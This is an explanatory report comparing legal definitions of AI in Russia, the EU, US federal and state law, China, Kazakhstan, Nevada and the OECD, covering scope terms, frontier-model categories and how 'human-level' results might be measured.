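# Legal definitions of AI and which frontier systems they cover: human comparison, technique and thresholds

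## What a legal definition of AI decides and how the five sets of rules are built

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no settled meaning in computer science, so legislators who want to regulate it have to define it. They usually do this in a list of terms near the start of the law. The entry for "AI" or "AI system" is the law's scope definition, which determines whether the law applies to a given piece of software. Russia, the European Union (EU), the United States, China and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states that drafts common standards, have each produced at least one such definition. The differences between these definitions matter most for frontier systems, the AI models or systems that are among the most capable at a given time. Several of the laws target frontier systems specifically, but bring them into scope in different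 ways.

A company reads the scope definition to find out whether it must comply. The definition also gives the notice that courts in many countries expect before the state punishes anyone. It limits the regulator too, because an agency has only the powers that the legislature gave it, so a company can challenge a fine for software that falls outside the text. Loose wording can also confuse officials. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in Seattle, where city employees did not count automated licence-plate readers or software that compares booking photographs as AI, although the first relies on character recognition and the second on facial recognition. If a rule required oversight of "AI", staff in such a city could report in good faith that they had none.

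### Three ways of writing a definition

A human-comparison definition covers systems that imitate human thought or match human results. If a law covered "software that translates as well as a professional translator", someone would have to choose the translator, the languages and the number of errors to allow before applying it.

A technique-based definition classifies a system by how developers built it or how it produces its outputs. For example, a law on "software that learns from data" covers both a spam filter and a frontier chatbot, but not a benefits calculator whose rules programmers wrote by hand, however much harm that calculator does.

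The third way is to set a capability threshold, which is based on what a system can do. Regulators can test the ability directly or use a stand-in that is easier to count. One stand-in is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Another stand-in is the number of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Drafters often combine the methods, and the narrower of Russia's two definitions uses all three.

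A legal definition is over-inclusive if it covers systems that the law's purpose does not require it to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that the purpose does require. Neither error can be identified from the wording alone, without considering the law's purpose. For example, covering spam filters is over-inclusive in a law against catastrophic accidents but appropriate in a law on the automated screening of private messages.

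Coverage can also change while the text stays the same. This is called definitional drift, and it happens when the technology changes or people come to interpret the words differently. A law on "programs that play chess at master level" would have covered a few research machines in the mid-1980s and would cover a free phone app today. By contrast, the everyday meaning of "AI" tends to shrink. Krafft and colleagues quote John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term, as saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." A judge who gives the term its ordinary meaning ten years after enactment may therefore read the law to cover less than its drafters intended.

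### Researchers and policy documents in 2019

Krafft's group wanted to know whether the people who build AI and the people who write policy on it meant the same thing by the term. They sorted definitions with a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. It classifies each definition by whether it concerns thinking or behaviour, and by whether it holds the machine to a human standard or an ideal one, such as correct inference or success at a set goal. Definitions with an ideal standard overlap with technique-based ones, though they are more about function than method. The scheme has no category for capability thresholds, which came into AI law later.

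The group surveyed AI researchers twice, in May and July 2019. In the first survey, 98 researchers rated six technologies without being given a definition of AI. 93% agreed at least somewhat that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is AI, 80% agreed for licence-plate readers and 74% for booking-photo software. They were split on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with 60% agreeing. Only 11% agreed for an infrared camera, and nobody did for binoculars. The researchers mostly agreed on which technologies were AI, even though they could not have agreed on a definition. Eighteen also wrote their own definition, and 72% of those definitions used an ideal standard. The second survey offered 86 researchers one sample definition of each type, and 65% preferred an ideal one. When asked directly which characteristic mattered most, 66% chose an ideal standard.

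Krafft and colleagues reviewed 40 English-language policy documents that governments, companies and non-governmental organisations published between 2017 and 2019. Of the definitions they found, 57% emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

The group also checked its own judgement by counting the definitions that contain the word "human", which made up 62% of those in the policy documents and 28% of those from the researchers. This check is weaker than it looks, because a word search would classify the 2019 OECD definition as a human comparison for its phrase "human-defined objectives". The same paper recommends that definition to policymakers as a model.

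The study is now mainly of historical interest. Eighteen written definitions are a small sample, and the two people who coded them initially agreed on only 56%, so the second survey is stronger evidence. The documents were largely guidelines and statements of principle, some from companies such as Microsoft, which makes them weak evidence of what legislatures would enact. Krafft's group repeated both surveys in 2019 with 108 and 44 researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, and reported the same pattern. No outside group appears to have repeated them since.

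One of the paper's premises is also out of date. The paper treats human comparison as suited mainly to "hypothetical future technologies", so that such a law could miss the systems already in use. But *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026), by two lawyers at the Russian firm Lidings, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples of models that fit a text requiring human-level results. Human comparison may have other faults as a drafting method, but it no longer excludes today's frontier systems by default.

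### The scope definition and the regulated category

Krafft's group looked for one definition in each document, but most of the binding laws described here have at least two. The scope definition sets out what counts as AI. The regulated category is a narrower defined term, such as "frontier model", to which the law attaches its duties. If a system meets the scope definition but falls outside the regulated category, its developer has no duties under that law.

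It is therefore quicker to start with the article that imposes a duty, see which defined term it uses, and test the system against that term before asking whether the broad definition adds a condition. Much of the political bargaining is also over this second layer, the regulated category. In 2026, legislators in Moscow, Albany and Brussels changed the reach of their AI rules by rewriting or narrowing it.

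The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status and dates | Scope term | Regulated category | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: Federal Law No. 243-FZ on supporting AI development | Passed 8 July 2026, published 26 July; general provisions in force 1 September 2026, most duties from 1 March 2027 | Artificial intelligence | Large foundation model; within it, "sovereign" and "national" models | Security measures, operating rules and documentation for sovereign and national models; user notices and labelling tools more widely |
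| EU: AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, as amended by Regulation 2026/1744 | In force 1 August 2024, amendment 27 July 2026; general-purpose model duties since 2 August 2025; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | AI system | Prohibited practices; high-risk AI systems; general-purpose AI models, with a stricter tier for systemic risk | Bans; risk controls and conformity assessment; model documentation and copyright policy; evaluation and incident reports in the stricter tier |
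| US federal definitions | Statutes for fiscal year 2019 and of 2020, in force | Artificial intelligence | None for frontier developers | Tasks for federal agencies |
| California: SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect 1 January 2026 | AI model | Frontier model; large frontier developer | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York: RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; in effect 1 January 2027 | AI model | Frontier model; large frontier developer | Close to California's, with additions on incidents and ownership disclosure |
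| Illinois: SB 315 | Signed July 2026; in effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Artificial intelligence | Frontier model; large frontier developer | Close to California's, plus independent audits |
| China: national measures | Generative AI measures in force 15 August 2023; labelling measures 1 September 2025 | Generative AI technology (no general definition of AI) | Generative AI services offered to the public | Lawful training data, content control, labelling; security assessment and filing for some services |
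| China: local regulations | Shanghai in force 1 October 2022; Shenzhen 1 November 2022 | Artificial intelligence | Mainly the local AI industry | Mostly support and promotion |
| OECD Recommendation on AI | Adopted May 2019, revised 2023 and 2024; not binding | AI system | None | Principles for governments and AI actors |

### Russia

The first version of the Russian bill covered the whole AI market, but the legislature narrowed it to large foundation models before adoption, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Pepeliaev Group. The adopted text still defines AI by comparing technology with human cognition and human results, as summarised in the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). But its opening clause, quoted in Кузнецов's *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России*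 (2026), confines the law to the development, deployment and use of large foundation models. To qualify, a model must have at least one billion parameters and produce human-level results, among other criteria. Thotahewage and Tarasenko read the criteria as cumulative, so a model that fails one of them should be outside the law.

The law also creates two privileged kinds of large foundation model, sovereign and national. Both must have a developer under Russian control, use Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and be officially confirmed to comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A sovereign model is Russian-made at every stage, while a national one may contain openly licensed foreign components. Pepeliaev Group stresses that the developer duties (security measures, operating rules, technical documentation) fall only on developers of these two kinds.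 OpenAI can therefore be free of those duties even if its models meet every criterion for a large foundation model.

Some lighter obligations apply more widely. From 1 March 2027 anyone who provides a large foundation model for use must tell users who owns the rights to its output, and model owners must make it possible to embed an AI warning in generated audio, video and images. Websites and other platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let users label such content if certain other conditions are met. Users have a right to label it but are not required to.

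The larger risk for a foreign developer is exclusion, because the government may decide where only sovereign or national models are allowed. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) names government information systems as a sensitive area. Systems that already use other models on 1 March 2027 have until 1 September 2032 to switch, provided their data stays in Russia.

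Much of the law has yet to be worked out in detail. The Association of European Businesses notes that the authorities have set no specific penalties. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house, called it a framework law and wanted deputies to return to its main provisions before the end of the year, according to the house's own announcement, Государственная Дума's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). The announcement also presents the definition of AI as a basic one for Russian legislation. The definition does little in a law limited to large foundation models, so it may prove most useful to drafters of other statutes, who can borrow it.

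### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets different rules for several categories of AI. Article 5 bans certain practices. Article 6 identifies high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or border control, and later articles impose the heaviest product-safety duties on them. The central term for frontier developers is "general-purpose AI model", which means a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires evaluation, risk mitigation, cybersecurity and incident reporting for models with "systemic risk".

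The EU AI Act defines an AI system and treats a model as a component of one. A company that trains a frontier model and sells a chatbot built on it must therefore classify both the model, under the general-purpose rules, and the chatbot, under the system rules. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, sole responsibility for overseeing the system when one provider develops both the model and the system, as described in CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

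The same amendment also changed coverage by narrowing one term in the second layer, "safety component". An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, software that only assists users or optimises performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. A factory's scheduling tool may therefore leave the high-risk category while remaining an AI system. The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The transparency duties in Article 50 largely kept their start date of 2 August 2026, but generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their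 output.

### The United States

Congress defined AI in section 238 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 and again in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. These definitions guide government research, coordination and purchasing, but impose no duties on companies that train frontier models. States have begun to impose such duties despite federal resistance. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York and Illinois both legislated after this one was signed.

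California, New York and Illinois share a template. Their laws apply to developers of frontier models, meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserve the heavier obligations for "large frontier developers" with annual gross revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The broad definition of AI has little effect on which models are covered, because any model above the compute threshold will almost certainly meet it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version one chamber sent to the other, takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a statute on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses, and adds that the term includes generative AI.

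California's law requires frontier developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Some of these requirements apply only to large developers. New York likewise requires only large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as Davis Polk (2026) explain. Illinois goes further by requiring covered companies to hire independent auditors, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) call a first for a state AI law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

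New York's amendment of March 2026 shows how much the last term in the chain can matter. The original act identified large developers by a compute-based test. Legislators replaced that test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as reported in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A young laboratory with rich investors and few customers could have met the old test by training a very large model. It can now train the same model and stay under the revenue threshold, though it would still be a frontier developer, with the lighter duties. California's law has applied since January, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementation, lists which companies should be subject to such policies among the design choices the state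 has yet to make.

### China and the OECD

China has regulated AI through separate measures on particular services. The most important for frontier systems are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to a company that develops the same model and keeps it in-house. Providers must use lawful training data and control and label content. Those whose services could shape public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not define AI in general, so their scope and regulated category are almost the same.

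Some local laws do define AI in general terms. Shanghai and Shenzhen both adopted regulations in 2022 to promote their AI industries, and both define AI by comparison with human intelligence. The definitions serve mainly to identify the industry each city will support, so a firm may want to be covered.

The OECD Recommendation has a scope definition but no regulated category. It sets out non-binding principles for governments and for those who build or use AI. Its influence lies in its wording, which Congress and the EU both drew on. Congress closely followed the 2019 version in the 2020 act, and the EU's negotiators aligned the AI Act's definition of an AI system with the 2023 revision.

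## Definitions that compare the system with a human: the texts

Russian drafters have defined AI in nearly the same words since 2019, first in a national strategy, then in a law for Moscow, and now in the 2026 act. The wording comes from Decree 490, which President Putin signed on 10 October 2019. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). In that translation, AI is "a set of technological solutions" that can imitate the cognitive functions of people. A parenthesis beginning with "including" mentions self-learning and the ability to find answers without following a preset algorithm. The set must also produce results on specific tasks that are "at least comparable" to those of human intellectual activity.

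### The Russian wording, part by part

A "set of technological solutions" is broader than a program. The strategy includes infrastructure, software, and data-handling procedures and services in the set, and it counts databases as technological solutions. Under this definition, AI could include the servers as well as the model. A company that rents out servers cannot tell from the definition alone whether it supplies AI or only the hardware it runs on.

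Imitation of human cognitive functions is harder to define, because the decree does not say how closely the machine must follow human thought. If software had to work the way a brain does, hardly any commercial product would qualify. The strategy's examples suggest a looser meaning, because engineers can build systems such as computer vision, speech recognition and decision support without copying how a person sees, hears or decides.

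The word "including" in the parenthesis allows two readings. Self-learning and search without a preset algorithm may be abilities that every AI system must have, or they may only be examples of cognitive functions. A historical passage in the strategy supports the stricter reading. It describes expert systems, which follow rules written by people, as the forerunners of machine learning, and it dates AI to when systems began to derive rules from data. On this reading, a benefits calculator is not AI, however good its results. But the passage is background, and a court could give it little weight.

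"Self-learning" also describes many current products poorly, since developers often stop training a model before releasing it. The narrower definition in the 2026 law avoids this problem by covering software that "is being trained (has previously been trained)" on datasets, in Pepeliaev Group's translation.

The strategy calls systems that solve only highly specialised problems "weak" AI and reserves "strong" AI for a system that could think, interact and adapt like a person. The definition requires results only on specific tasks, so even a program that only reads X-rays can qualify if it reads them as well as a human. The text does not specify which human to compare the program with or how to prove that it performs as well.

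### From "comparable, as a minimum" to "comparable or exceeding"

The definition in Decree 490 applied only for the purposes of the strategy. In April 2020, Federal Law 123-FZ adopted it in statute and created a special regime for AI in Moscow, due to run from 1 July 2020 to 1 July 2025. Clifford Chance's *Moscow Acts as Test-bed for Russian AI Regulation* (2020) translates the law's test as results "at least comparable" with those of human intellectual activity, so the standard was the same as in the decree.

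A company had more to gain than to lose from being covered by either instrument, because the strategy promised state support and the Moscow regime aimed to make development easier. Russia still had no general AI statute that could impose duties based on the definition. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) traces several attempts to write one, beginning with a 2016 draft on "smart robots". All three authors work for Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat model and so belongs to the regulated industry.

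A copy of Decree 490 saved in December 2022 has the Russian phrase *сопоставимые, как минимум*, "comparable, as a minimum". Decree 124 of 15 February 2024 replaced it with results comparable to those of human intellectual activity "or exceeding them". It also added ten definitions to the strategy, including one for large foundation models, according to Neznamov and colleagues. DataGuidance's *Russia* also lists "artificial intelligence model" and "strong artificial intelligence" among the new terms. The category that Russia now regulates was therefore in a planning document more than two years before it was in a law. The 2026 bill used the 2024 wording at its first reading, according to the Moscow City News Agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ*, which reproduced both of the bill's main definitions.

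The change matters less than it seems to for systems that outperform people. "Comparable, as a minimum" set a lower limit but no upper one, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster already met it. But "comparable" can mean "at about the same level", in Russian as in English, so a developer could have argued that results far beyond any person's are not comparable with human work. "As a minimum" was already a good answer to that argument, and "or exceeding them" rules it out. Systems that perform worse than people fall outside both versions.

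Kazakhstan has since adopted a shorter form of the same test. The text that its lower house published in September 2025 defines AI as a functional ability to imitate cognitive functions characteristic of humans, with results comparable to or exceeding those of human intellectual activity. It leaves out the set of technological solutions, the specific tasks and the parenthesis on self-learning. The president signed the law on 17 November 2025 and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law “On Artificial Intelligence”*. The law sets safety, transparency and accountability requirements for AI systems in general. The human comparison may therefore have more practical effect in Kazakhstan than in Russia, where a model must also meet several other conditions before the law applies.

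### The comparison inside Russia's regulated category

The 2026 law compares the system with a human in its definitions of AI and of a large foundation model. The two comparisons differ in ways that could decide a case.

The definition of a large foundation model describes a computer program "intended to perform intellectual tasks" at a level comparable to or exceeding human results. It does not mention imitation of human thought or refer back to the broader definition, which includes an imitation test. A developer might argue that the broader definition also applies because the defined term contains the words "artificial intelligence", but without a cross-reference the argument is weak.

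The two definitions also set different tests. Under the general definition of AI, the technology must make it possible to obtain human-level results, whereas a large foundation model must be "intended" for human-level work. A developer's design documents and advertising therefore become relevant, and a model that falls short of its purpose could still be covered. Thotahewage and Tarasenko paraphrase the condition as a model that "performs" at that level, which leaves out the element of intent.

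The two versions also differ on the number of tasks. Interfax summarises the category as programs that carry out a large number of intellectual tasks at the level of a human, which would require a model to match people across a wide range of work. The wording that the Moscow agency reproduced separately requires that the program be intended for intellectual tasks at human level and that people use it for a large number of different tasks. A model could meet both conditions if it is intended to reach human level in some kinds of work and users also give it many other tasks that it does badly. The longer wording should prevail over a news summary, and it covers more models.

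The sentence that sets these conditions also requires training on datasets, a purpose such as prediction or decision-making, use as a basis for other software, and at least one billion parameters. Thotahewage and Tarasenko count six cumulative conditions in all, so the human comparison can only exclude models from the law. The law does not cover a program with 500 million parameters, even if it surpasses every expert. If a program has two billion parameters, its owner can still avoid the law by showing that it was never meant for human-level work. Owners therefore have a reason to understate what their programs are meant to do, unless they want the benefits of sovereign or national status, which give them a reason to overstate it.

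### How the March 2026 draft shrank

The Ministry of Digital Development published its first draft on 18 March 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (Paschenko, 2026), a legal analysis written the same month, found that the draft covered everyday use of both domestic and foreign AI by citizens and organisations. Paschenko's main complaint was vagueness. The draft described its approach as risk-based but contained no classes of risk. It named sovereign and national models without explaining how they differed, and it added "trusted" models for government information systems and critical infrastructure but left the criteria to later rules. Paschenko also thought legislators had to know which form of AI they meant, such as chatbots, search services or agents, because each might need its own regime. That objection applies to any broad definition of scope, whether or not it mentions humans.

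A presidential council on civil legislation also criticised the draft for contradicting the Civil Code and undermining copyright. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the bill later lost its ban on cross-border AI solutions and its provisions on trusted models, liability and copyright in works that AI creates. The rewriting began before the bill reached parliament. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* describes a version that had been cut to 13 articles before the government considered it, with no mandatory labelling and a scope already limited to large foundation models.

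Denuo concludes that traditional machine learning, computer vision and narrow tools such as website recommendation systems now fall outside the law. This is too broad for computer vision, because a large general-purpose model that also interprets images could meet all the conditions, but it holds for most specialised image software. The 2019 strategy, by contrast, lists computer vision first among AI technologies.

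### Section 238(g) in the United States

Congress took the opposite approach to combining tests. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 says that AI "includes" five kinds of thing, so a system needs to fit only one, and something that fits none might still qualify:

1. A system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience and improves when exposed to data.
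2. A system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
3. A system designed to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures and neural networks.
4. A set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task.
5. A system designed to act rationally, including a software agent or robot that achieves goals through perception, planning, reasoning and similar abilities.

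Only the second and third entries mention human-like qualities. The second covers systems that perform tasks requiring human-like abilities, even if the machine does the task in some other way. The third covers systems designed to think or act like a human. It gives neural networks as an example, which is odd because a neural network that forecasts electricity demand does neither. The list's mixture of thinking, acting, human and rational standards closely resembles the textbook scheme that Krafft et al. used to sort definitions in 2019.

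The human comparison in this text hardly matters for frontier systems, because the first entry already covers any model that learns from data. The definition's breadth did little harm in a section that told the Defense Department to organise its work on AI, but it mattered more once officials attached duties to the same words. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget used section 238(g) in memorandum M-24-10, which set risk-management rules for federal agencies, and added notes on how to read the definition. Under those notes, no system was too simple to count as AI, but agencies could leave out automation that only follows rules defined by people. The office replaced the memorandum in 2025, but the notes still illustrate how much interpretation the five entries need before an official can apply them to a list of software.

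### Shanghai, Shenzhen and human-like services

Shanghai and Shenzhen both define AI with versions of a phrase common in Chinese technical writing, "simulate, extend and expand human intelligence". Article 3 of Shanghai's regulation covers theories, methods, technologies and application systems that use computers or computer-controlled machines to do this, and that perceive the environment, acquire knowledge and use it to obtain the best results. Article 2 of Shenzhen's regulation covers the use of computers or computer-controlled devices to simulate, extend "or" expand human intelligence, by methods such as perceiving the environment, acquiring knowledge and deduction.

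The verbs "extend" and "expand" make these definitions cover more than imitation. A system that finds patterns no person could see extends human intelligence, whether or not it resembles it. This is easier to argue in Shenzhen, where the three verbs are joined by "or" and meeting one is enough. Neither city's definition requires results at human level, so a poor translation program still counts as AI. Shanghai's "best results" is an ideal, and it would be strange to read it as a condition that every product must satisfy. Read broadly, "extend" could also cover a pocket calculator, which extends a human ability. Under a regulation that mainly promotes an industry, officials can refuse to subsidise calculators without litigating the definition.

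The Cyberspace Administration of China used a different comparison for companion chatbots in its draft interim measures on human-like interactive services, published in December 2025 and open for comment until 25 January 2026. The draft applied to products that simulate human personality traits, thinking patterns and communication styles and interact emotionally with users in mainland China. It would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Scope articles can change after consultation, so a provider would need to check for a final text before relying on this wording.

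This draft addresses the danger that people may become attached to, or dependent on, a program because it seems like a person. It would probably not cover a frontier model that writes code through a programming interface, but it would cover a much weaker model that plays a devoted friend.

### Nevada's definition of 2011

Nevada's Assembly Bill 511 of 2011, the first US state law on self-driving cars, defined AI as the use of computers and related equipment to enable a machine "to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". It defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without the active intervention of a human operator.

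Taken literally, this made human behaviour part of the test for a car. Engineers want a self-driving car to behave unlike a human driver in some ways, for example by watching every direction at once and never getting tired, so a manufacturer could have argued that its car did not mimic a human. The opposite problem, that the definition covered too much, got more attention. The law professor Ryan Calo wrote in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) that the original law treated any substitution of AI for a human operator as autonomous driving. Critics pointed out that cars already on sale did this, for example when a crash-avoidance system braked for the driver. By Calo's account, the state had to repeal the law and pass a new definition.

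Senate Bill 313 of 2013 replaced the definition of AI with one of "autonomous technology", meaning technology installed on a vehicle that can drive it without the active control or monitoring of a human operator. The bill expressly excluded driver aids such as emergency braking, parking assistance and adaptive cruise control, unless they enable the vehicle to drive without such control or monitoring.

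Calo's explanation accounts well for the exclusions. It explains less fully why the legislature dropped the term "artificial intelligence", because the 2011 text did require a vehicle that drives itself, and the legislature could have added exclusions and kept the rest. More likely, the legislature dropped the term because it was no longer needed once the question was whether the equipment could drive the car, not whether it drove like a person. The 2013 text still mentions a human, but only as the operator whom the technology makes unnecessary.

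### Thinking, behaviour and results

These texts mix three comparisons between machines and people: how the machine works with how people think, how it acts with how people act, and the quality of its output with the quality of theirs. The same system can count as AI under one comparison but not another.

A chess engine plays better than any person, but it does so by examining vast numbers of positions, which is not how people play. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Its behaviour was human enough to impress some users, but it did not reason and could not do a therapist's job. A psychologist's computer model of memory may be built to forget as people do, which makes it resemble human thinking, but be useless for any practical task. A current chatbot converses like a person and matches or beats people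 on many tasks, but researchers disagree about how far its inner workings resemble thought.

The table shows which comparisons each text uses.

| Text | Human thinking | Human behaviour | Human-level results | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: AI | Imitates cognitive functions | No | Comparable or better on specific tasks | Both required |
| Russia: large foundation model | No | No | Intended for human-level intellectual tasks | Required, with five other conditions |
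| Kazakhstan: AI | Imitates cognitive functions | No | Comparable or better | Both required |
| US: section 238(g) | Designed to think like a human | Designed to act like a human | No | Any of five entries is enough |
| Shanghai: AI | Simulates, extends and expands human intelligence | No | No; "best results" instead | Joined by "and" |
| Shenzhen: AI | Simulates, extends or expands human intelligence | No | No | Any of the three verbs |
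| China: draft on human-like services | Simulates patterns of thinking | Simulates personality and communication style | No | With emotional interaction |
| Nevada, 2011: AI | No | Duplicates or mimics behaviour | No | Single test |

Whether a system is covered depends as much on how a definition combines its criteria as on the comparison with a human. Under the Russian definition of AI, the owner of a chess engine could accept that its results are superhuman and still dispute that it imitates cognition. The same engine is AI under section 238(g) if it learned from data. The large foundation model category avoids the dispute about imitation. This is an improvement because lawyers can at least test results, while a court would need a theory of the mind to decide whether a model thinks as people do.

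### Why drafters compare machines with people

One reason for comparing the system with a human is that voters and legislators understand the comparison at once. *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (Goncharuk, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, explained the new law by describing large foundation models as able to solve tasks at the level of a human, such as writing text and music, drawing and analysing data. It did not mention the law's figure of a billion parameters. Few readers know what a parameter is, but most have some idea of what a competent writer or illustrator can do.

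A law that defines AI by human-level results is also neutral between techniques, since it would cover a neural network, a rule-based program or a method not yet invented, provided the output was good enough. L. V. Borisova's *О понятии искусственного интеллекта…* (2024) proposes basing the definition on the "black box" principle, which sets aside a system's inner workings, so that the definition does not depend on the current state of technology. The Russian texts are only partly neutral. The general definition refers to self-learning, and the definition of a large foundation model requires training on datasets, so a hand-written program with superhuman results would still fall outside the regulated category.

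Comparison with human thinking is less neutral, because it implies a claim about how the machine works. Fonotov and Bednyak (2024) argue in *Искусственный интеллект: ожидаемое или неминуемое?* that the original idea of AI as a way to model human mental functions by computer does not match what researchers do, partly because too little is known about those functions. A legal definition that uses the phrase "imitates cognitive functions" has the same problem. This matters little when the definition is used to determine who may receive support, but more when a company is contesting a fine.

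Drafters also copy definitions from earlier texts, which keeps a strategy, a city experiment and a federal law consistent and saves officials from reopening a settled argument. But a definition that is adequate for a list of research priorities may be too loose for a law that imposes duties. Russian legislators dealt with this by adding conditions, and Nevada's by dropping the comparison with a human.

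## Deciding whether a system's results are comparable to a human's

Russia and Kazakhstan both define AI partly by whether its results are comparable to or better than a person's, but neither text includes a method for making the comparison. A regulator or court applying either definition must therefore choose which people and tasks to use in the comparison and how to measure success. It must also decide how close the results must be to count as comparable, what date the comparison applies to, and which side must supply the evidence.

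An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. A company sells a program that looks for mistakes in business accounts. In a test set with 100 planted mistakes, the program finds 80 in two minutes. The regulator gives the same set to several groups of people working without AI. The accountants who use no software need five hours.

| Comparison | People | Program | Program is |
|---|---|---|---|
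| Untrained adults, average | 45 | 80 | Above |
| Accountants without software, average | 80 | 80 | Equal |
| Accountants with ordinary checking software, average | 91 | 80 | Below |
| Best of 20 accountants without software | 93 | 80 | Below |
| Mistakes found on every one of four attempts, accountants without software | 70 | 62 | Below |
| Mistakes found per hour, accountants without software | 16 | 2,400 | Above |

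The first four rows all use the same score of 80. The "equal" in the second row also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that 60 of the mistakes are arithmetical and 40 involve judgement, such as an overvalued building. The program finds 58 of the first kind and 22 of the second, and the average accountant finds 46 and 34. Both find 80 in total, but the program is much better at arithmetic and much worse at judgement. A lawyer could defend any of these comparisons as a reading of "comparable to human results".

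### Which human

Researchers often test people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers, and then report the result as "human level". Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that such claims depend as much on the people tested as on the machine. They report that on one set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the field average about 70% and leading models 85–88%. Most adults would be guessing, so if the legal standard is an ordinary adult, a much weaker model could also count as comparable to a human on these questions.

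To address this, Romero and colleagues grade each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. The difficulty level is the negative logarithm of that share. With base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is level 3. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they gave a language model the results of known groups, mostly from school and cognitive tests, and had it estimate the worldwide share. They told it to allow for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and language.

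They checked the method by having the language model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version made only small errors. The method still seems better suited to research than to enforcement. The check covers only people who sat the tests, which leaves out much of the world, and a developer facing a fine could object that one language model had set the human standard for judging another.

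*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A doctor or an AI system reads a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests. One language model has the case file and reveals findings only on request. Another grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or higher counts as correct. The Microsoft team tested 21 doctors from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, and its own system, MAI-DxO, in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors with different roles. The human doctors averaged 19.9% correct, and the best reached 41%. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO scored 85.5%.

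All 21 doctors were generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines, medical websites or language models. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports newer results with the ban on outside resources relaxed. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on the same 304 cases the AI scored 83%, physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36%, and physicians without them scored 22%. On more typical emergency cases the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

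References alone thus raised the human standard by 14 points. Specialists might raise it further, because a generalist would refer many of these patients to them. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison is with a single doctor or a hospital team, but neither study tested a team, so a regulator who chose that standard would have no figure to use.

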